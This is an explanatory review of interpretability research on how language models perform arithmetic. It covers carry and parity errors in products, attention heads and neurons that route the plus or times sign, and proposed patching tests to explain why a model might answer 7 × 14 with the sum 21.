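Long multiplication ends with an addition, so the same noise might explain errors in products. Bolton and colleagues tested this on 16,991 products, ranging from two one-digit numbers to a three-digit number times a four-digit number. They gave five small models prompts in the form "7 × 14 =" and allowed at most ten tokens for the answer.

When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, its error rates did not follow a bathtub curve, as errors were not concentrated where the potential was close to a whole number. The formula's best fit had R² = −1.74, which means that it predicted the error rates worse than their average would have. Accuracy still generally fell as more columns produced a carry.

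Carries can be much larger in products than in sums. With three addends, the carry potential stays below 3. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 81 + 81 = 162, and the potential at the hundreds is just over 17. The network also has to multiply each pair of digits before adding the results, and any of these steps could go wrong. Bolton and colleagues fitted a single noise level, so noise that grows with the size of the carry could still play a part.

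A specialised network can represent large carries systematically. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on four-digit products encodes each carry as an angle on a ring, and that its remaining errors are almost always off by one. The larger models that Bolton and colleagues tested had a different pattern of errors.

When Qwen3.5-2B got a tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was odd or even like the correct one in 92.7% of 3,542 cases. Chance would give 44.4%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits match (0, 2, 4 and 6 if the correct digit is 8). The effect varied widely between models.

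| Model | Wrong tens digits that were correctly odd or even | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The Llama and Gemma models did no better than chance. Llama 3.2 normally groups up to three digits into one token, but separating the digits with spaces did not produce the effect. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these models may have been too inaccurate to show it. But low accuracy alone does not remove the effect. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers right, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the correct parity.

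The units digit is less informative. Wrong digits there had the correct parity 89.8% of the time, but the model's general preference for even digits would alone produce a rate of 79.1%. The parity pattern disappeared in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, where 64% and 85% of the errors, respectively, were off by one. Those columns look more like the additions that Wen and colleagues studied, although only the largest products have digits there.

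It is unclear why a network would lose a digit but keep its parity. *Convergent Evolution* recovered both parity and the last digit almost perfectly from the number embeddings of eight pretrained models, so the difference probably arises when the network calculates the product, not when it stores the operands. One possibility is that the network places numbers on a circle with period 20, where 98, 78 and 58 share a position. A model that relied on this circle could get the tens digit wrong by 2 or 4 but not by 1. Researchers have found waves with this period in Llama 3.1 8B during addition, but nobody has linked them to the errors in Qwen.

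### 7 and 14 in columns

Bai and colleagues write column multiplication as

s_k = Σ aᵢbⱼ for all i + j = k

c_k = (s_k + r_k₋₁) mod 10

r_k = ⌊(s_k + r_k₋₁)/10⌋

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, c_k is a digit of the answer and r_k is the carry to the next column. Addition uses the same last two lines, but s_k is simply a_k + b_k.

| Column | 7 + 14 | 7 × 14 |
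|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 4 = 11, so write 1 and carry 1 | 7 × 4 = 28, so write 8 and carry 2 |
| Tens | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 7 × 1 + 2 = 9 |
| Answer | 21 | 98 |

In the addition, the potential for the carry into the tens is 1.1. With σ = 0.05, the noise model gives about a 2% chance that the carry disappears and the answer becomes 11. In the product, the potential is 2.8 for the carry into the tens and 0.7 + 0.28 = 0.98 for a carry into the hundreds. The same formula would predict an unwanted 1 in front of the answer, as in 198, about a third of the time. These figures are only illustrations, because Wen and colleagues fitted the noise to much longer sums and the formula does not fit first digits or products.

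A wrong carry cannot turn 98 into 21, whatever the noise level, because the units column receives no carry and the last digit would still be 8. The network has to add in both columns to give 21.

If each column has its own neurons, the operation could also go wrong in only one of them. This would produce two other answers.

| | Tens digit of the product | Tens digit of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Units digit of the product | 98 | 28 |
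| Units digit of the sum | 91 | 21 |

Suppose each column independently had a 10% chance of using addition. The model would give each of the mixed answers, 91 and 28, about 9% of the time, and 21 only 1% of the time. If a model gave 21 more often than either mixed answer, the mistake probably happened when the network selected the operation, before the columns separated. In a model with one token per digit, the columns are not independent, because the second run receives the first run's digit as input.

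This pair would be a poor choice for such a test because 91 and 28 are both multiples of 7. With 8 and 12, the product is 96, the sum is 20, and the mixed answers are 90 and 26. Since 20, 90 and 26 are not multiples of 8 or 12, they would be harder to mistake for slips in the times table.

The digit account can describe what an operation error would look like, but it does not explain why a network would add when the prompt contains a × sign. The closest evidence compares addition with subtraction. For each layer and digit position in Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues took the 100 neurons with the highest Fisher scores for each operation and measured the overlap between the two sets. On average, the overlap was 19% for the units, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. The operator therefore seems to affect which neurons are used for each digit.

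Baeumel and colleagues did not test multiplication, which would need a different grouping of problems. They grouped problems by the two digits in the same column, but the tens digit of 7 × 14 depends on the 7 in the units column.

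## How the plus or times sign reaches the answer

A network has to treat 7 and 14 differently when the sign between them changes, whether it rotates numbers, combines rules or works column by column. In "7 × 14 =", Llama 3 produces its answer at the equals sign, two tokens after the ×. Attention heads must therefore carry information about the operator forward to that position, either separately or already combined with information about 14.

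The plus or times sign must combine with the operands in a nonlinear step, in either an attention layer or an MLP. The sum of 2 and 3 is 5 and their product is 6, but the sum of 1 and 5 is 6 and their product is 5. Replacing + with × therefore has to shift the model from 5 towards 6 in the first case and from 6 towards 5 in the second. If the sign only added a fixed vector after the last layer, replacing it would favour the same number both times.

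### Swapping one operator for another

Stolfo and colleagues began the research on how information about the operator reaches the answer. Besides changing the operands, they patched GPT-J's activations between questions that differed only in the operator, such as one asking for the sum of 11 and 7 and another asking for their product. They patched one attention layer or MLP at a time, at a single token, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers, here 18 and 77, changed.

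Patching had large effects in the early MLPs at the operator's token and, at the last token, in the middle attention layers and the middle and late MLPs. Information about the operands follows the same route. For each of the four operations, the effect of the MLPs at the last token peaked around layers 19 and 20 of GPT-J's 28. The operations therefore share layers, though they may use different neurons within them.

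To compare the late MLPs' role across tasks, Stolfo and colleagues calculated their share of the total effect,

share = Σ_late log(1 + E) / Σ_all log(1 + E)

where E is the effect of patching one MLP at one token. The lower sum covers every MLP at every token, and the upper sum covers only those at the last token in the second half of the network.

| Difference between the two prompts | Share of the late MLPs in GPT-J |
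|---|---|
| Operands | 40.2% |
| Operator | 31.4% |
| Operands, with the same result | 4.4% |
| A number to copy from the prompt | 8.7% |
| The subject of a factual question | 4.2% |

The late MLPs matter much less when the model only has to copy a number or recall a fact. But the 31.4% for the operator doesn't show that these MLPs respond to the operator itself, because changing the operator also changes the result. A control would need two numbers whose sum equals their product, and the only such pair of positive whole numbers is 2 and 2.

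The prompts also contained two solved examples of the same operation as the question, so GPT-J could have picked up the operation partly from them.

### Heads that matter for one operation

Stolfo and colleagues patched whole attention layers, so they could not tell which heads carried the information. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested individual heads in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024). They replaced each head's output on sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with its output on nonsense versions such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to".

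Fewer than 5% of the heads had much effect, and these mostly attended to the operands and operators. When the researchers disabled the important heads and MLPs by replacing their outputs with averages from the nonsense sentences, accuracy fell by around 70%. However, replacing "plus" with "nothing" removes any reason to calculate, so a head that responds to this change may indicate that a calculation is needed without specifying addition.

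Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, tested the four operations separately. They used Llama-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and zeroed one head at a time while the model answered 1,600 two-digit problems. Removing any one of 976 heads made little difference, and only three removals reduced overall accuracy by 10% or more.

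| Operation | Intact model | Without head 22 in layer 17 | Without head 9 in layer 15 | Without head 19 in layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 96.8% | 42.9% | 83.2% | 92.5% |
| − | 94.4% | 72.3% | 84.6% | 93.2% |
| × | 56.6% | 50.5% | 50.9% | 51.3% |
| ÷ | 51.4% | 48.2% | 29.5% | 13.8% |

The head in layer 17 matters mainly for addition and subtraction, and the one in layer 14 for division. Multiplication has no comparable head. Even on one-digit products, removing the most important head, in layer 20, lowered accuracy only from 93.0% to 86.7%. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 8B needed 20 heads for multiplication but only six for each of the other operations. Several heads may contribute to multiplication, or some may compensate when another is removed.

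Arithmetic is divided among attention heads differently in GPT-J. Removing any one of the five heads with the largest overall effect left accuracy on addition at 94% or higher. Removing one head in layer 13 cut accuracy on subtraction from 78.6% to 41.8%, and removing one in layer 0 cut accuracy on multiplication from 71.0% to 53.0%. Removing the layer 0 head also hurt subtraction, so that head is not dedicated to multiplication.

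An operation-specific head might convey the operator, but it might instead hold the operands in a form that only addition uses, or help retrieve a result such as 3 + 5 = 8. Yu and Ananiadou favour the retrieval explanation, because removing the head in layer 17 hurt additions about equally whether or not the next digit depended on a carry. They think the head stores information needed for one-digit sums, which longer sums also use. But they measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the model multiplied instead once the head was removed. Answering 7 + 14 with the product, 98, would be much stronger evidence that the head conveys the operator.

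### From heads to neurons

To find out how the head in layer 17 affects the answer, Yu and Ananiadou compared each neuron's contribution with the head intact and with it removed. They measured contribution by how much the neuron's vector raised the log probability of the answer. For "3 + 5 =", one of the largest drops was in neuron 3,696 of layer 28, whose vector favours "8", "eight", "VIII" and words for eight in other languages. Removing the head reduced this neuron's activation from 6.21 to 0.95.

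Two other important neurons, in layers 19 and 25, also favour tokens for eight. The vector from the neuron in layer 19 helps activate the other two, so a small early signal can grow in later layers. Across all one-digit additions and subtractions, zeroing the 99 most important neurons for each problem reduced accuracy to zero. Zeroing all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 reduced it by only 3.9%.

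These neurons act after the network has selected the operation. A neuron that favours 8 could help with 2 × 4 as well as 3 + 5, so its activity indicates the answer but not how the network reached it.

In the same study, the researchers searched the first 16 layers for neurons that prepare the inputs. Many neurons there add vectors that look meaningless when decoded directly but resemble number words after an attention layer's matrices transform them. The researchers selected 1,953 neurons whose transformed vectors matched at least two tokens related to numbers or operations. Removing them lowered accuracy on one-digit additions and subtractions by 53.9%, compared with 2.6% for the same number of random neurons. Information about an operator or operand can therefore be present in early layers in a form the logit lens doesn't show.

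### When the operator and operands arrive

Baeumel and colleagues used the logit lens to see what reaches the answer position in GPT-NeoX-20B during addition and subtraction. Operands that became the top-ranked token did so around layer 21 of 44 on average. The operator appeared much later. On sums with larger numbers, "+" had an average probability of 0.99 after the attention step in layer 37, and this pattern occurred in 97.6% of the prompts. On smaller sums, "+" appeared in layer 36. The minus sign appeared in layer 30.

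For the smaller sums, the network must have used the operator before "+" became visible, because the correct answers emerged as early as layer 26 and usually ranked first by layers 32 to 34.

A patching experiment in the same study supports this. The researchers ran prompts such as "78 + 62 =" and replaced the attention output at the last token with the output from "78 − 62 =". Making this swap in layer 14 alone lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%. Information about the operator therefore affects the answer more than 20 layers before the lens shows it. The plus sign that appears in layers 36 and 37 may have nothing to do with choosing the operation.

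Baeumel and colleagues also examined GPT-2 XL, which correctly answered only 8% of the smaller additions and none of the larger ones, compared with 97% and 79% for GPT-NeoX-20B. The operands reached the answer position in GPT-2 XL too, so missing inputs alone don't explain its failures. In GPT-NeoX-20B, operands became the top-ranked token only after attention steps, whereas in GPT-2 XL they did after both attention and MLP steps.

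The researchers suggest that arithmetic depends on attention bringing in the inputs and MLPs combining them. Evidence from two models that differ in size and training is not enough to establish this. Zhou and colleagues raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on sums to over 99% with further training, so the model can learn to add. A better test would be to look for these separate roles in GPT-2 XL before and after such training.

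### The operation first, then the numbers

Word problems usually have no operator sign, so the model has to infer the operation from the text. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied how the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B does this. They used templates in which the names and numbers can change but the problem's structure stays the same. The model solved only 24.1% of these problems without written working, and Qu and Gomes analysed 1,200 of the ones it got right.

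Probes were trained at the position just before the answer to detect the story's people and objects, the operations, the operand numbers and the final answer. By layer 22, accuracy for people and objects had fallen from 78% to 53%, close to chance, while the operations had become detectable. The operand numbers became detectable only at layer 40, where accuracy jumped from chance to 77%. Accuracy for the final answer rose from chance at layer 40 to 93% at the last layer.

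The operation probe might partly rely on wording, because words such as "each" and "left" hint at an operation. Testing it on unfamiliar templates reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. On SVAMP, a separate collection of word problems, the probe reached 90% accuracy at layer 22 and 98% from layer 36.

Qu and Gomes therefore used patching to find out when the operations affect the answer. They paired problems with the same story and numbers, one of which required an extra operation. They then copied the vectors at the question's tokens from the shorter problem into the longer one and measured the effect as

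ρ = (ℓ\* − ℓ_long) / (ℓ_short − ℓ_long)

where each ℓ is the log probability of the longer problem's correct answer. The subscripts stand for the unpatched runs on the two problems, and ℓ\* is for the patched run. A value of 1 means that the model treats that answer as it would if it had received the shorter problem, and 0 means that the patch has no effect.

Changing the question's vectors had an effect of about 1 before layer 22 but only 0.21 by layer 36, apparently because later positions had already received most of the information they used about the operations. When the paired problems differed only in their numbers, the effect fell from 0.62 at layer 39 to 0.26 at layer 40.

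These tests cover many forward passes because the model wrote out its working. Qu and Gomes also patched the answer position when the model answered directly, using pairs with different numbers. Copying the whole vector had an effect of 0.12 at layer 39 and 0.48 at layer 40. Copying only the attention output in layer 40 had an effect of 0.32, so attention seems to bring the numbers to the answer position in that layer.

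Two other models go through the same stages in the same order, although at different depths.

| Model | Total layers | Story details fade | Operations settled | Operand numbers arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 22 | 36 | 40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 11 | 27 | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 23 | 31 | 37 |

The operation the model performs also depends on particular attention heads. With 297 heads disabled in layers 23 to 36, Llama-3.3-70B solved only 2% of the problems it had previously solved, mostly because it used the wrong operation or left one out. With the same number of randomly chosen heads disabled in other layers, it still solved 98% of them.

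Here the operator appears before the operands, whereas the logit lens showed the operands first in GPT-NeoX-20B. Much of this difference probably comes from the lens. Patching showed that the operator already mattered in layer 14 of GPT-NeoX-20B, about a third of the way through the network, and Baeumel and colleagues think attention brings in both the operator and the operands in layers 12 to 19. In Llama-3.3-70B, the operations become readable about a quarter of the way through.

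The tasks also differ. A model solving a word problem has to work out what to calculate, whereas the prompt "7 × 14 =" gives the operator. The results for word problems therefore don't show that the × in "7 × 14 =" reaches the answer position before 7 and 14 do.

### Looking for an operation vector

If a model stores the operation separately from the numbers, researchers might be able to change one without changing the other. An operation vector would be a direction in the residual stream that makes the model add or multiply. Replacing the addition vector with the multiplication vector while the model processes "7 + 14 =" should then change the answer from 21 to 98, provided the replacement happens before the model combines the operation with the numbers.

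The closest established technique uses function vectors, which summarise the effect of solved examples in a prompt. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) applied it to three-operand problems in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*. They averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many prompts containing a solved example. They then selected the heads whose averages most increased the probability of the correct answer, combined those averages into one vector, and added it to the residual stream for prompts without an example.

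| Model and number format | No example | Function vector | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, numerals | 48.6% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Pythia-12B, words | 25.7% | 44.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, numerals | 30.0% | 55.0% | 76.7% |

In Pythia-12B, the vector was as useful as a real example when the problems used numerals. Polyakov and colleagues think it mainly conveys the expected format of the answer. They say it is unlikely to represent any particular operation, because they averaged over examples with different operations.

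Other experiments in the same study support this explanation. The researchers collected problems that Pythia-12B answered correctly only when given a solved example, and then altered the example.

| Example before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 100% (by selection) |
| Operands replaced by unrelated words or symbols | 69.4% |
| 1 + 3 + 4 = 15 | 37.4% |
| 1 + 3 + 4 = eight | 30.6% |
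| 1 + 3 + 4 = fifteen | 29.2% |
| Result replaced by an unrelated word or symbol | 0% |

An example with a correct result in the wrong format hurt performance slightly more than one with a wrong result in the right format. Polyakov and colleagues conclude that consistent formatting guides the models more than the particular symbols or the correctness of the example. But the difference is modest, at about 7 percentage points, and the model often copied the inconsistent format. If it wrote "fifteen" where the test expected 15, it may have calculated correctly but still been marked wrong.

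None of these altered examples changed the operator, so the results don't show that a model would ignore a + in the example when the question contains a ×. Patching at the operator tokens in the question also affected Llama-3.1-8B, and more than it affected Pythia-12B, so the operator's position may play a larger role in some models.

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (2025) comes closer to studying an operation vector, using a task in which a model must infer from examples what constant to add to a number. But the operation is always addition, and a vector that made the model add 5 would also have to specify the 5, so its success would not show that the model represents addition separately from the constant.

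### Where the operator acts on the operands

The operator could combine with the operands in several places. In "7 × 14 =", the vector at 14 can already depend on the ×. Or information about the × could reach the equals sign separately and change what attention heads copy from 7 and 14. It could also act later, by changing which MLP neurons respond to the two numbers.

Stolfo and colleagues leave some doubt about the earliest of these possibilities. Their main text locates the early effect of changing the operator at the operator's own token, but an appendix locates it at the operands. If the appendix is right, the operator may already affect how the network represents the numbers. Some of their prompts also put the operator first, as in "the product of 11 and 7", so it can affect the vectors at both operands. The network may therefore combine them earlier in that wording than in "11 × 7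 =".

Baeumel and colleagues propose that GPT-NeoX-20B treats one operand as the input to a function and uses the operator to turn the other operand into that function. For 7 × 14, the model might build something like "multiply by 7" and apply it to 14. They base the idea on how often the logit lens showed only one operand, but that pattern may reflect the limits of the lens more than how the model calculates.

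In *Interpreting Arithmetic Reasoning in Large Language Models using Game-Theoretic Interactions*, Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) divide a model's output score into the effects of combinations of input words. They report that models solve one-operator problems partly through interactions between the operator and the operands, while weaker models rely more on interactions with background words. Any model that can both add and multiply must combine the operator with the operands somehow, but this result does not identify the layer or token where that happens.

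The method that Feucht and colleagues used for months could help locate it. Researchers would train it to find directions that carry only the operator at the answer position, then copy the values along those directions from "8 × 12 =" into "7 + 14 =". If the answer became 98, the model would still have been storing the operator separately from the numbers at that layer. If it became 96, the copied directions would already contain the product of 8 and 12. Repeating the test at each layer would show where the outcome changes, but there appears to be no published experiment of this kind for addition and multiplication.

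## Why a model might give 21 for 7 × 14

No published experiment appears to show why a language model would answer 7 × 14 with the sum, 21. Research on operators and arithmetic neurons suggests three possible reasons. The signal from the × sign may be too weak or come too late, the same neurons may support both the sum and the product, or the format of the prompt may stop the neurons for multiplication from firing properly. The model may also be continuing the sequence 7, 14, 21, though this explanation is conjecture.

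Any account of this error has to explain why the model gives the sum, 21, as well as why it doesn't give 98. A model that fails to multiply correctly could just as well answer 91 or 78, which are much closer to the product.

### A weak or late × sign

The network may fail to multiply if the information about the × that reaches the equals sign is weak or arrives after the MLPs have started to combine 7 and 14. It would then answer 21 only if it adds by default when the operator is unclear. That default is an assumption, though it would make sense if training text contains more sums than products.

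Nikankin and colleagues traced how information about the operator moves through Llama 3 8B and found three attention heads that matter for all four operations. At the equals sign, a head in layer 2 attends to the operator, one in layer 15 to the second number and one in layer 16 to the first. Performance did not fall when they stopped earlier attention from bringing information from other tokens to the positions these heads read, so each head seems to copy information about a single token. For 7 × 14, the equals sign would then receive the ×, the 14 and the 7 separately, and the network would combine them only there.

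The head in layer 2 is therefore a possible weak point, because a fault there could leave the network with both numbers but no operator. However, the reduced network for multiplication includes 17 other heads, and some of them may also carry information about the operator. A late operator signal is a less likely cause in this model, since the operator arrives 13 layers before either number.

There are weaker hints from GPT-NeoX-20B that timing matters. In experiments by Baeumel and colleagues with larger numbers, the model got 95% of subtractions right but only 79% of additions. With the logit lens, the minus sign became readable at the answer position seven layers before the plus sign. But the plus sign affects the answer long before the lens shows it, so the lens is a poor guide to when information about an operator reaches that position.

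The researchers also gave the model problems with two operators, such as 75 + 16 − 48. The model got at most 12% right for any combination of signs. When the two signs differed, the lens did not consistently show both signs at the answer position. A missing sign could explain some of these failures, but the model did no better when both signs were the same.

Models might also misread an operator while writing out their working. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) lists reading "−" as "+" among the possible errors in chains of additions and subtractions. In written working, though, the model may copy the wrong sign into its text and then calculate correctly with it, which is different from processing the right sign but failing to use it within a single pass.

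The most direct test of this explanation would be to compare the strength of the × signal at the equals sign between wrong and right answers. If a weak signal causes operation errors, it should be weaker when a model answers 21 than when it answers 98.

### Sums and products in the same neurons

The second explanation is that the sum, 21, gains support even when the network represents the × correctly. Rules that apply only to products cannot favour 21 over 98, so this support would have to come from elsewhere, such as neurons used for both addition and multiplication.

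The clearest example of one circuit serving two operations comes from small transformers that add and subtract. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 networks, mostly with two or three layers, on one or both operations, using numbers of 5 to 15 digits. For 14 of the networks that learned both, they first copied in the weights of a network that could already add, then trained the enlarged network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition.

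Each pair of digits can give three results in these tasks. For 7 and 4, the sum ends in 1, the difference 7 − 4 is 3, and 4 − 7 gives 7 after borrowing 10. The network needs this third result when the whole answer is negative. Many attention heads computed all three results at once. Other heads read the operator and the sign of the answer, and the last layer used this information to select one of the three.

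In one such network, Quirke and colleagues counted how many of the copied parts ended up being used for each task. Each part is an attention head or MLP layer at one token position.

| Task | Copied parts in use, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Addition | 42 |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 40 |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 29 |

Most of the parts were used for at least two of these tasks. Networks that learned both operations from scratch also developed similar sharing, so it isn't just a result of copying the weights.

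Patching confirmed that the networks select between results they have already computed. In one network, the researchers took a subtraction problem and replaced the activations that control the selection with those from an addition. The network then gave the correct digit for the sum 96% of the time. Changing the activations along a single direction never had this effect, so that network, at least, has no simple operation vector.

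If a language model computed both the sum, 21, and the product, 98, and then failed to select the product, it would answer 21. But sharing parts of a network between operations need not make such failures common. One network for six-digit arithmetic, which started with weights copied from an addition network, made no errors on a million test questions.

Another experiment suggests that damaging a shared circuit doesn't always make a model perform the wrong operation. Quirke and colleagues took a six-digit network and kept only the parts they had identified as important, replacing the activations of the rest with averages. Accuracy on subtraction fell to about 50% of its original level for positive answers and 37% for negative ones, but every answer still had the correct sign. A sum in this task is never negative, so the network must still have been subtracting in the problems with negative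 answers. Restoring about ten attention heads, which carried the amount borrowed from one column to the next, brought accuracy back to at least 94%.

Addition and subtraction can keep some of their data separate even within the parts of a model they share. In the network the researchers examined most closely, both kinds of subtraction represented borrowing along nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The direction for carrying in addition was almost perpendicular to the borrowing direction, with a similarity of about 0.21.

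The networks never learned to multiply, which may be harder to combine with addition because products also depend on digits in different columns.

Language models also use some of the same components for different operations, such as the late MLP layers that Stolfo and colleagues identified in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues found that the important neurons for two operators in Llama 3 8B overlap by about 70% on average across all six pairs of operators, so the overlap for addition and multiplication could be higher or lower.

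The researchers also list the attention heads for each operation. The 20 heads for multiplication include four of the six for addition and all six for subtraction. Three of the four heads that addition and multiplication share are the ones that fetch the two numbers and the operator. Both calculations need these inputs, so sharing these heads does not mean that the network adds when it should multiply.

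Addition and multiplication can also share neurons harmlessly. One neuron in layer 16 of Llama 3 8B fires when the first number is at most about 50, which could be useful for both sums and products. A neuron in layer 31 raises the logits of numbers from 250 to 259 and fires for sums in roughly that range. It could do the same for products without affecting 7 × 14.

The error could come from neurons that respond to the sum of the two numbers even when the operator is ×. Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons separately for each operator, so the overlap figure does not measure how many neurons do this. Researchers could find them by taking the neurons that matter for both operations and checking whether their activations on multiplication problems follow the sum.

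Nikankin and colleagues found that support for the correct number is slightly weaker when a model answers wrongly. This would make it easier for the model to give another number, but it does not show that the other number would be the sum, 21.

### The right neurons in the wrong state

A model that can multiply 7 by 14 may still fail when the question comes in a particular format. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. The models had to produce each answer as a single token. The table shows how many of 2,520 products they got right.

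| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |

Llama 3 8B got 621 products wrong in symbols but only 78 wrong in code. It therefore got at least 543 of those 621 right in code, so it could usually calculate the products it got wrong in symbols.

All three models did best in code, and the smallest did better on word problems than on symbols, so the advantage of standalone calculations that *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reported does not fully explain these differences.

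Naganna and colleagues then asked whether the model uses different neurons for each format or the same neurons in different ways. For each format, they ranked neurons in the second half of the network by how much their activity at the last token affected the answer. They used a fast gradient-based approximation to pick the 2,000 most promising neurons in each layer, then patched those one at a time. Neurons that ranked near the top in all three formats formed the shared group.

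Replacing this group's activations with averages badly damaged performance in every format, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. Many of the shared neurons also followed similar rules across formats. For multiplication in Llama 3 8B, 20.1% had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, compared with 2.4% expected by chance.

The main experiment used calculations that a model got right in one format but wrong in another. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one and left everything else unchanged. For example, if a model got 7 × 14 right in code but wrong in symbols, they would copy the activations from the code run into the symbol run.

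| Operation in Llama 3 8B | Failures in symbols that copying corrected |
|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | More than 97% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% |
| Division, copying from word problems | About 90% |

For addition and subtraction, this took no more than 50 neurons per layer. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost nothing. Results for division were less consistent when the activations came from code, and copying more neurons could make them worse. Naganna and colleagues suggest that the larger groups included neurons whose behaviour is specific to code.

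They conclude that most failures occur because the shared neurons are in the wrong activation state, and that the model does not switch to a different circuit. For 7 × 14, the model would have the neurons for the product, but the format would make them fire too weakly or in the wrong combination.

The experiment doesn't show what put the shared neurons in that state. They are in the layers where the answer forms, so their activations in the successful run may already contain most of the information that the answer is 98. Copying those activations could then correct the output whatever had gone wrong earlier, including the loss of the ×. The intervention left attention and the first half of the network unchanged, so it could not locate an earlier fault.

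This explanation also leaves open why the wrong answer would be the sum. A format could favour addition if the prompt had already prepared the network to add, for example by listing sums before 7 × 14. If the prompt contained only 7 × 14, something else would have to make the network add.

### Counting in sevens

Besides being the sum of 7 and 14, 21 is the next number after them when counting in sevens. Some of a model's training text contains the sequence 7, 14, 21, and learning to continue it might raise the logit of 21 even when the prompt is "7 × 14 =". The model could then answer 21 if the logit of 98 is low. This explanation is conjecture.

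Indirect evidence suggests that arithmetic and the continuation of number patterns can use the same features, since Claude's "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a table of observation times. A model might therefore continue the sequence 7, 14 by adding 7 to get 21, which would be another way for addition features to become active in a multiplication problem.

The explanation works only for certain pairs of numbers. If a sequence goes from a to b in equal steps, the next number is

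b + (b − a) = 2b − a

Continuing the sequence 7, 14 in equal steps gives 21, which is also the sum of 7 and 14. The next number equals the sum only when the second number is twice the first. For 6 and 13, the next number is 20 but the sum is 19, so a model that answered 6 × 13 with 19 would not be continuing the sequence.

The prompt also looks very different from a list, because the × and equals signs indicate a calculation. A model that ignored them whenever the numbers formed a sequence would make mistakes on many easy problems, such as 2 × 4 and 3 × 6.

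### A test that could separate the explanations

A proposed test uses the matched prompts "7 × 14 =" and "7 + 14 =", along with "6 × 13 =" and "6 + 13 =". The product of 6 and 13 is 78, and their sum is 19. Rules about the times tables should not favour 19 because, unlike 21, it does not continue the sequence started by the two numbers and is not a multiple of either.

Llama 3.2 3B would be a suitable model because it has a single token for each of these numbers and makes plenty of mistakes. It got 883 of the 2,520 products wrong in the symbol format used by Naganna and colleagues. Researchers could first count how many of its wrong answers are sums. There may be few, since the errors that Bolton and colleagues measured in Qwen3.5-2B were mostly too small for the answers to be sums. Even when the model answers 98, researchers can check the logit of 21 to see whether the sum had any support.

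The next step would be to change only the operator's signal. Let h₊ be the output that attention brings from the operator to the equals sign in "7 + 14 =", and h× the corresponding output in "7 × 14 =". Researchers would replace this output with

h(α) = h₊ + α(h× − h₊)

where α sets the strength of the ×. A value of 0 gives the plus signal, 1 gives the normal times signal, and 1.5 gives a stronger one. In Llama 3 8B, the head in layer 2 would be an obvious place to start, although other heads may also carry the operator. Researchers should replace the heads' whole outputs, because Quirke and colleagues could not change the operation along a single direction.

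The effect of each replacement can be measured with

D = z₉₈ − z₂₁

R = (D_patched − D₊) / (D× − D₊)

where z is a logit after the last layer, and D₊ and D× come from the two unpatched prompts. Suppose D is −6 for the addition, 4 for the multiplication and −1 after patching. Then R is 0.5, so the patch has moved the model halfway from addition to multiplication. For 6 and 13, the same formula would use 78 and 19.

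Researchers would also record the logits of both answers after every layer. A trained probe would help in early layers, where the logit lens is unreliable. Researchers should compare the logit of 19 with those of 17 and 21, which are also odd and about the same size. Otherwise, they might think the model had calculated the sum when it only had a general preference for small or odd numbers.

Finally, they would give the model the same products in Python and copy activations between the two formats. The explanations predict different results.

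| Explanation | Changing the operator's signal | Logits by layer for 7 × 14 | Result for 6 × 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or late × | Strengthening the × turns wrong answers of 21 into 98, and weakening it does the reverse | 21 rises first, and 98 overtakes it late or not at all | The same pattern with 19 and 78 |
| Shared neurons | Strengthening the × helps 98, but 21 keeps some support | 21 and 98 rise in the same layers, even when the answer is correct | 19 and 78 also rise together |
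| Wrong state for the format | Strengthening the × has little effect, but copying shared neurons from code restores 98 | 98 stays low in symbols and rises in code | 78 shows the same difference between formats |
| Sequence habit | 21 keeps its support even if a meaningless symbol replaces the × | 21 rises whether or not the network has registered the × | 19 gains no extra support, though 20 might |

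Reversing the numbers is another way to test whether 21 comes from continuing the sequence 7, 14. The product and sum stay the same, but the next number after 14, 7 is 0. If 21 is an equally strong competitor in both orders, the sequence is probably not the reason.

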